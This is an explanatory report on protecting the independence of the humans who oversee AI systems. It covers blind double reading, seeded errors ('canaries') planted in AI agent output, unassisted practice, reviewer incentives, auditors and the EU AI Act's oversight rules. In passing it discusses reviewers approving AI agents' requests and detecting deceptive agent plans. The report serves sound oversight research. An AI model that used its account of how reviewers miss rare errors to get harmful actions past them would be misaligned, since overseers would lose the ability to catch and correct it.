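A first reviewer who also settles disagreements may abandon a correct answer or cling to a wrong one. Blind double reading avoids this by having two readers judge each case without knowing each other's verdicts, and someone else settle any disagreements.

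If a person and an AI read each case independently, the person can't copy the AI's answer on a particular case, whatever the rewards for agreeing. The person also has to examine each case in full, which helps counter information loss and provides regular practice. But a person who has internalized the AI's general standard will still apply it.

Breast cancer screening provides the most evidence, although both readers have usually been people. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second reader who didn't know the first one's decision raised the number of cancers found in 99,013 screens from 616 to 698. Finding those 82 extra cancers meant calling back 530 more women who turned out not to have cancer.

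That result shows the value of a second reader, but not of blinding. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer et al., 2015) examines a Dutch program that switched between blinded and unblinded second readers every month. Screening caught 83% of cancers in the blinded months and 76% in the others. The program also called back more women in the blinded months, 3.3% compared with 2.8%.

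*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which used data on about 1.1 million women in England, found that second readers were more likely to call a woman back if they could see that the first reader had done so. Hiding the first reader's decision was associated with slightly fewer callbacks overall and no clear change in the number of cancers found.

The difference may come from how each program handled disagreements. The Dutch program called back every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so having readers judge more independently led to more callbacks. In England, further readers settled disagreements, so if the second reader just went along with a callback, no one reconsidered it. This mixed evidence may be why European guidance, which used to recommend blinding, now recommends it only for research.

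Asking reviewers not to look at the first verdict is a weak form of blinding, and software that hides it is safer. In an earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, second readers tried to form their own opinion before seeing the first reader's report, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the report had influenced them.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer, and a second person decides when they disagree. The simulation used existing answers from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. The procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

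This happened because the procedure corrected an AI error only when the first person and the tiebreaker were both right. Suppose people are right on 70% of yes-or-no cases and an AI on 77%, and their errors are independent. The procedure would get 81% of cases right, better than either alone. But it would correct only 49% of the AI's errors (0.7 × 0.7), while one person working without the AI would get 70% of those cases right.

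Gaube and colleagues distinguish between catching an AI's errors and making the combination of person and AI better than either alone. Tiebreaking by vote achieves the second but weakens the first. An employer who mainly wants to catch errors should have someone investigate disagreements instead of voting on them. If the investigator in the example is right 95% of the time, the procedure corrects 67% of the AI's errors and gets 91% of all cases right.

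The investigator would have to look at 39% of cases, which could be expensive. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the person and the AI disagreed on 22% to 49% of cases. Blinding also can't expose a mistake that the person and the machine both make.

### Seeded errors

To find mistakes that both the person and the machine have missed, an employer needs cases with known answers. The employer can hide known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest planting them in the output of AI agents.

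Airports have done something similar for decades with threat image projection software, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has a few seconds to raise the alarm, and then sees a message showing whether they caught the test image.

Seeded errors can reveal the effects of damage by any of the four routes, but they don't prevent it. An overseer will miss more of these errors whether they have adopted the machine's standard, stopped looking at other evidence, started to approve everything out of caution or lost the skill. The employer would need other tests to find out which of these had happened.

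Seeding may also improve attention by making errors less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and others later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. A test with many seeded errors could therefore overstate how well an overseer catches errors on ordinary days, when they are rare.

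There is little public evidence on whether test images help screeners catch more real weapons, partly because governments keep detection rates secret. Doing well on test images doesn't guarantee that the whole checkpoint works. American airports were already using test-image software in 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past security in 67 of 70 tests, which covered body searches as well as X-rays.

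### How much a small test can show

Suppose an overseer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. Their catch rate in the test is 80%, but someone whose true rate is higher or lower could get the same result by luck. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.8), n is the number of seeded errors (50), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so this overseer may be missing anywhere from one error in nine to one in three.

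Detecting a change is harder because both measurements are uncertain. If the overseer's true catch rate falls from 80% to 70%, two tests of 50 seeded errors each have only about a 21% chance of detecting the drop. The table shows how many seeded errors each test would need for an 80% chance.

| True catch rate falls from 80% to | Chance of detection with 50 per test | Needed per test for an 80% chance |
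|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9% | About 1,100 |
| 70% | 21% | About 290 |

A slow decline is easy to miss for the same reason. Suppose the overseer's true catch rate drops by one percentage point a month, and the employer plants 50 errors every month. Chance alone typically makes two months' results differ by about 8 points, which hides the decline. Even if the employer fits a trend line to a year of results, covering 600 planted errors, it has only about a 50% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 69%.

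Pooling results helps. An employer with 20 overseers would have 1,000 results a month, which is nearly enough to detect a five-point fall across the group but not to tell which overseers were getting worse. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005) similarly recommend combining airport screeners' results over time, using a large and representative set of images, and allowing for differences in how hard the images are.

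### When overseers recognize the test

Overseers may also learn what seeded errors look like. An airport screener who sees the same picture of a gun several times may remember it. In other jobs, a fake case might stand out because it has no earlier correspondence or contains a more obvious mistake than real cases do. Colleagues can also warn each other about the fake cases they have seen.

Suppose 30 of the 50 seeded errors follow a familiar pattern, and the overseer catches all of those but only 10 of the other 20. Their overall score is 80%, but their catch rate on unfamiliar errors is 50%. If the overseer learns to recognize more patterns, the score could rise even while their ability to catch new errors falls.

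An employer can check whether overseers have learned to recognize seeded errors by comparing how often they catch new and reused ones. It can also base seeded errors on real mistakes that auditors found later, and retire each one after a few uses. But auditors can supply only the mistakes they have noticed, so nobody will know to plant a kind of error that the machine, the overseers and the auditors all miss.

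Seeding takes up reviewers' time, and the employer must make sure that a planted error does no harm if a reviewer misses it. A fake diagnosis must never reach a patient, and a dangerous command added to an agent's plan must not run. The employer also needs to count how often reviewers reject good output.

Overseers can game a score based on seeded errors, especially if they lose pay or rank for missing one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed seeded error, or "canary", with a break, a change of task or more training. Overseers then have less reason to focus on catching the seeded errors at the expense of their actual review work.

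### Regular work without the machine

If seeded errors show that overseers are losing skill, or that new ones never acquired it, one remedy is to have them do some of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular exercises without AI to prevent deskilling. These exercises may also limit information loss by giving people a reason to gather evidence that the machine would have ignored.

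In a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration reported that pilots' errors in hand flying had increased. It encouraged airlines to let pilots practice flying by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low.

Practice seems to preserve manual skill. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with more recent practice, such as those on short-haul routes who land more often, generally flew more precisely. The researchers didn't assign the routes, so other differences between the pilots may have contributed.

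But practicing a task may not preserve the skills needed to check it, since automation seems to weaken pilots' ability to diagnose failures more than their manual flying. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. Overseers probably need to practice finding and explaining faults as well as doing the underlying job.

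Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) measured the effect on oversight more directly in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants in a flight simulation had to notice when an automated engine monitor failed, while doing two other tasks by hand. At first they missed many failures. Some then took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes, and they caught significantly more failures after handing it back to the automation. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the practice probably restored their attention or reminded them what to look for.

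Nobody knows how much practice AI overseers would need. After the centers in the Polish colonoscopy study introduced AI, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI caused the drop, working without AI part of the time wasn't enough to prevent it.

Unaided work is also slower, and it can be worse for the people it affects. A hospital that turns off a helpful AI to keep its doctors in practice may miss growths that the AI would have found. Practicing on old cases with known outcomes avoids this problem and lets the employer measure skill. But people may not take the exercises seriously, or may use AI anyway, as many participants did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots.

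### Breaks, rotation and fewer requests

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Breaks protect the attention reviewers need to use whatever independent judgment they have, but they don't block any of the four routes, because a rested reviewer may still face the same rewards and use the same narrow evidence. Rotation can also slow deskilling if some of the work is unassisted.

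European Union rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. Keeping one screen staffed therefore takes one and a half people, although screeners can do other jobs in between.

The evidence for a limit this short is mixed. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analyzed four months of test-image results from working screeners. Detection declined in longer shifts when many bags were coming through, starting within the first ten minutes. But in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), Daniela Buser, Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger found that screeners' performance stayed stable over an hour of simulated screening. The pace of work may matter more than how long it lasts. If so, a break would do little for a reviewer who returns to a quota that is still too high.

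Rotating reviewers is harder when each decision depends on earlier ones. An X-ray screener can start with the next bag, but someone who takes over reviewing an AI agent halfway through a long task has to learn what it has already done. Switching reviewers between tasks avoids this.

Employers can also reduce the number of decisions reviewers make. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting agents take some actions without approval, using software to check anything that doesn't require judgment, and grouping related changes for people to review together.

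In the earlier example, an agent makes 200 requests a day, one of them harmful. If software can safely clear 180 of the harmless ones, the user sees 20 requests, and one in 20 is harmful instead of one in 200. The user then has ten times as long for each request, and Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that people miss problems less often when they are more common. The danger is that the software clears the harmful request and the user never sees it.

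### A field study of oversight work

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, but overseers do the job for months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course, who oversaw an AI assistant that 159 students used for exercises. Each week, the tutors read at least five conversations and wrote feedback on how the AI had behaved.

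The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. After about two months, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the AI's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written.

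Tutors used the new version for about three weeks. They liked being able to choose and share conversations, and most felt more competent at the task, but they still doubted that their work mattered. They also noticed that they had judged the same behavior to be a problem in one conversation and desirable in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can expose such conflicts, but somebody still has to decide how the AI should behave.

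The study offers little evidence about independence or accuracy, because it didn't measure whether tutors caught more of the AI's errors. Some of the popular changes could weaken oversight. Tutors who choose the most interesting conversations may leave errors in the dull ones, and tutors who read a colleague's comments first may adopt that colleague's mistakes. An employer could keep both features but assign some conversations at random and hide comments from tutors until they have recorded their own verdicts.

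The table matches the procedures to the four routes. None of the procedures reliably prevents internalization, but seeded errors can reveal it if the correct answers come from a source other than the machine.

| Procedure | Routes it can block | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment and other forcing | Information loss; conformity pressure, if nobody scores the first verdict on agreement | Moderate that it can reduce reliance on wrong advice, but results are mixed and overall accuracy rarely improves |
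| Blind double reading | Conformity pressure and information loss; may slow deskilling | Good that seeing a first verdict influences human readers; mixed on outcomes; only simulated for a person paired with an AI |
| Seeded errors | None directly, but can reveal damage from all four | Good as a measure if there are enough varied errors; weak that they improve real detection |
| Regular unassisted work | Deskilling; perhaps information loss | Moderate in aviation; untested as a safeguard for AI overseers |
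| Breaks and rotation | None directly, but protect attention; rotation to unassisted work may slow deskilling | Mixed in airport screening; untested for AI agents |
| Changes to the review interface | None shown | Weak: eight tutors and no measure of errors caught |

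## Which rules and institutions protect overseers' independence?

Review procedures protect overseers only if the employer acts in good faith. A company can withhold the AI's output until reviewers have recorded their own judgments, then fire those who disagree with it most. Overseers' independence therefore also depends on how the employer scores them, who can dismiss them, and who checks the employer.

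### What to score overseers on

At naviHealth, a target tied to nH Predict's projections left case managers little room to disagree. Other scores distort reviewers' decisions in different ways.

| Score | How a reviewer could game it | Safer use |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | Copy its verdicts | Noticing sudden changes, with no pay attached |
| Speed | Approve hard cases unread | Planning how many reviewers to hire |
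| Later outcomes | Avoid whichever mistake is likelier to come to light | Pay, if random audits cover both approvals and rejections |
| Quality of written reasons | Have a language model write them | Feedback, with follow-up questions in person |
| Seeded errors caught | Learn what planted cases look like | Measuring groups of reviewers |

Speed targets are common, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly instead of examining it.

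Later outcomes are the most attractive basis for a score because they show whether the reviewer was right. But employers discover some mistakes more often than others. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability q that an output is wrong. The employer deducts M points for approving a wrong output and R points for rejecting a right one, and discovers these mistakes with probabilities d_M and d_R. The reviewer loses fewer points on average by rejecting the output when:

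q > d_R·R / (d_M·M + d_R·R)

If approving a wrong output does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the employer might set M at 9 and R at 1. If the employer discovers every mistake, reviewers will reject any output they think has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But suppose customers appeal every wrongful rejection, while audits find only a tenth of wrongful approvals. The threshold then rises to about 53%, so a reviewer does better by approving an output that has a 50% chance of being wrong.

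Dividing each penalty by the chance of discovery corrects this. A reviewer would then lose 90 points whenever an audit found a wrongful approval. The incentive is right on average, but one unlucky audit could ruin a careful reviewer's score, so the employer should audit more approvals or average scores over a long period.

Asking reviewers to justify their decisions can help when outcomes are slow to appear. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But reviewers can easily fake written reasons with a language model, so a supervisor would learn more by discussing a few randomly chosen cases with them.

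Reviewers can also game measures of how carefully they work. If the employer sets a minimum reading time, a reviewer can leave a case open without reading it. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. Reviewers can inflate override counts just as easily. These measures are more useful for finding overloaded reviewers than for deciding their pay.

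### Reviewers who don't gain from approval

A reviewer's independence is in doubt if their pay, or their manager's, depends on approval. American mortgage lending provides a precedent for separating pay from approval. Before the financial crisis, loan staff who earned more by closing loans could choose the appraisers who valued the homes, so an appraiser who gave low valuations risked losing work. The Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in 2009 for loans sold to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, barred those staff from choosing appraisers.

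Lei Ding and Leonard Nakamura found in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct on Appraisal and Mortgage Outcomes* (2016) that the code made inflated valuations less likely but also led to more low valuations, which made mortgages harder to get. An AI company that stopped product managers from choosing their own safety reviewers might similarly have fewer careless approvals but more delays.

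Even with separate roles, reviewers may hide problems they should have caught earlier. Andrew Hertzberg, Jose Maria Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied one remedy, rotation, at a bank in Argentina (*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, 2010). The bank routinely reassigned borrowers to new loan officers, usually after three years. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Reporting a problem hurt an officer's career, but less than having a successor expose it.

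Rotation therefore makes it riskier to keep quiet about a mistake. An employer could rotate the people who review AI systems by regularly giving one reviewer's system, along with its recent approvals, to a colleague. This only works if the colleague examines the old decisions and has no reason to cover them up. The employer also loses some soft information, since the new reviewer knows less about how the system usually behaves.

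### Protection for people who override

Overseers who have the power to stop a system may still be afraid to do so. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects a similar group of employees, data protection officers, who monitor how their own employer handles personal data. The employer may not tell them how to do this, or dismiss or penalize them for doing it.

The European Data Protection Board's *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) draws on more than 17,000 survey responses. Most officers reported that nobody instructed them on how to do their job, but the review also found that some lacked resources or had other duties that conflicted with the role. The responses are self-reported, and they don't show whether protected officers prevent more violations.

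Aviation shows that protection from punishment may not be enough. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and "go around" if the approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for going around. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) reports that pilots do so after only about 3% of unstable approaches. It found that many pilots and managers considered the official criteria unrealistic, and that managers tolerated breaches.

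An employer that promises not to punish overrides may therefore still see very few of them. Reviewers also need to believe that the standard is sensible and that their managers want them to apply it.

### Who hires and pays the auditor

Outside auditors can check whether an employer's overseers catch errors, but auditors hired by the employer have reasons to please it. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for a randomly chosen half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year,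 they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

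Credit ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival S&P charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012) that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P during those years. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose to match.

Six AI companies each have until December 31, 2026, to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of the company's models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders set the deadline on December 3, under an accord they had signed in September. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external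 auditor*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and has no penalty for missing a deadline. The external auditors may not be independent, because the companies will hire them, as the plants in Gujarat usually did. The hiring deadline doesn't settle whether a company can replace an auditor it dislikes, whether anyone will repeat the auditor's tests, or whether the public will see the results. The January standards could address these points.

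### Human panels that never see the AI's output

An auditor still needs something to compare overseers' verdicts with. One option is the kind of unexposed panel that can reveal drift in ratings. Its members would judge a random sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's output, and their pay wouldn't depend on their verdicts.

American schools have long had such a reference in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of students and gives no individual scores, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it. In 1998, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared it with Kentucky's own test, which the state used to reward or sanction schools. Gains in mathematics were about four times as large on Kentucky's test, so most of the apparent progress in that subject didn't carry over to the national test.

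The Research Excellence Framework, which helps decide British universities' public funding, offers a precedent for limiting human judges' reliance on metrics. Its expert panels read the work submitted. Some panels can consult citation counts, but none may use the prestige of the journal. *The Metric Tide* (2015), by James Wilsdon and colleagues, compared the panels' scores for almost 150,000 pieces of research with those that metrics would have given, and found that they differed too much for metrics to replace the panels. This doesn't prove that the panels were right, because there is no independent measure of research quality to check their scores against. The exercise is also expensive, costing an estimated £471 million in 2021.

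A panel for AI oversight could be much smaller because it would judge only a sample. Its members would have to work where they can't consult a language model, since many crowd workers now use one. Even then, their errors might overlap with the AI's, as suggested by the similar biases of early Metaculus forecasters and later language models. The employer would therefore still need some cases with known answers.

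### Using several metrics, or changing them

Employers can also make a score harder to game by combining several metrics, but only if one trick can't raise them all. After a 2010 reform, Italy required scientists who wanted to become professors to pass thresholds for at least two of three metrics: their number of articles, their citations, and an index based on both. More citations helped with the last two. *Citation Gaming Induced by Bibliometric Evaluation* (2019), by Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich, found that after the reform Italian researchers began citing themselves and one another unusually often compared with researchers in similar countries.

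An insurer that scored reviewers on agreement with its software, speed and customer complaints would have the same problem, because approving every claim the software accepts could improve all three scores. Also scoring reviewers on whether they catch deliberately planted errors would help, because they have to examine a claim to find one.

Changing the metric, or choosing it at random, makes it harder to prepare for. In 2003, the British government judged emergency departments in England on their waiting times in a period that hospitals knew in advance, and some drafted in extra staff for it. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood describe this in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) and recommend making assessment less predictable.

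Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analyze the idea in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, workers who don't know how much each task will count spread their effort more evenly, but they also bear more risk. For example, an employer might announce that a coin toss at the end of the month will decide whether it scores reviewers on how well they check documents or how well they check facts by phone. Reviewers then have reason to do both. Unlike workers on the freelance platform that hid its criteria, these reviewers know what might count.

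Replacing an established metric can be slow. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which researchers and publishers drafted in 2012, calls on institutions to stop judging scientists by the impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite a journal. Several years later, *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in Academic Review, Promotion, and Tenure Evaluations* (2019), by Erin McKiernan and colleagues, examined North American universities' promotion rules. It found that 40% of the research-intensive universities still mentioned the impact factor or something similar, and that most universities that mentioned it supported its use.

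### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Few laws require employers to adopt any of these protections. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

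When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other features, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. This resembles double reading, but the rule doesn't explicitly require either person to work without seeing the other's answer. It also allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and education, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, mainly because technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready. Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August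 2030. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives overseers powers but doesn't protect them when they use them. Article 26(2) requires employers and other organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article forbids an employer to score overseers on how often they agree with the system or to dismiss one who overrides it too often. The Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report violations of it, but rejecting a bad output isn't reporting a violation. By contrast, the Act requires the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems to be independent of the companies they assess.

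Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act also places the duty to address automation bias on the wrong party, the provider. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the organization using the system controls workload, training and what overseers are accountable for, which also affect automation bias. Providers might think a warning is enough to meet the duty. They might also design systems that encourage people to reject too many outputs, because the provision mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance.

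Enforcement would be difficult too. A regulator can't infer automation bias from one bad approval, and many decisions have no known right answer to check against. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend interpreting Article 14 as a duty to take measures that actually reduce automation bias. They also want technical standards to reflect current research and to hold both the system's providers and its users responsible.

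Training may not be enough to protect overseers' independence. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) points out that regulations assume people can oversee AI but provide no way for them to develop the ability. The 2026 amendments also weakened the Act's general training duty, which now requires organizations to take measures to support staff in learning about AI rather than ensure that they understand it well enough.

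### Can people do what the law expects?

These protections would achieve little if people couldn't oversee algorithms even under good conditions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasize that officials can use their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

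Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people are poor at judging which of an algorithm's outputs are wrong. For example, police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight. Most of the seven treat the ability to override the system as part of it, but letting people do so tends not to improve outcomes.

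Green's second objection is that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift blame onto frontline staff. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, makes a similar point in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then get public approval. Without that evidence, the agency couldn't use the algorithm in that way.

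Green's review gives strong reasons not to assume that oversight works, but it is weaker evidence that oversight can't work. Green cites one child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the other evidence concerns people who had no special protection or training, and Green didn't compare them with overseers who had both.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux argues that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, so institutions should plan for their failures, as democracies do with officials. Democracies limit officials' terms, have them decide in groups, make them give reasons and let courts review their decisions. Laux proposes applying principles like these to AI oversight. Rotation, double reading and outside audits fit this approach, but his argument is theoretical, and he doesn't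 test whether the whole set would work.

Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux, also accept that oversight can become symbolic and that overseers can become scapegoats. Their test of whether oversight reduces harm resembles Green's demand for evidence, but they would apply it to the whole organization, not just the frontline reviewer.

### The case for spending the money on better machines

Some of the effort that goes into protecting human reviewers might do more good if it went into making AI systems more reliable. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors. The final error rate is 2.5%, plus any correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If the company could cut the system's own error rate to 2% for what the reviewer costs, it would have fewer errors without the reviewer.

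Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone provide evidence for this view in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which pools 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better alone and increase it when the person was. Margondai and colleagues caution that results varied widely and that most of these experiments used simple systems older than the most capable language models. They still conclude that people's role needs to be redesigned rather than defended.

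Aviation regulators have sometimes given a machine's instructions priority over a person's. Airliners carry a system that warns of a possible collision and issues each crew an instruction to climb or descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew obeyed a controller who told them to descend, although their system's instruction was to climb. The other plane descended as its own system instructed, and the collision killed 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system over the controller when the two conflict.

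Automated checks work best when engineers can specify in advance what must not happen, such as two planes getting too close or an AI agent deleting a customer database. They are less reliable for deciding whether a post is hateful or an agent's plan is deceptive. A company could use a second AI model for such cases, but models tend to make similar mistakes, and this tendency is stronger in more capable models.

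Someone also has to verify that the improved system is wrong only 2% of the time. If independent experts checked 1,000 random cases and found 20 errors, the true rate would probably be between 1.3% and 3.1%. Checking a sample takes far less work than reviewing every case, so a company could employ fewer human judges and spend more on their training, time and protection. But sampling measures common errors much better than rare disasters, and it doesn't stop individual errors from causing harm. Green's approach would rule out using the system where one error could be catastrophic and neither automated checks nor human reviewers can reliably catch it.
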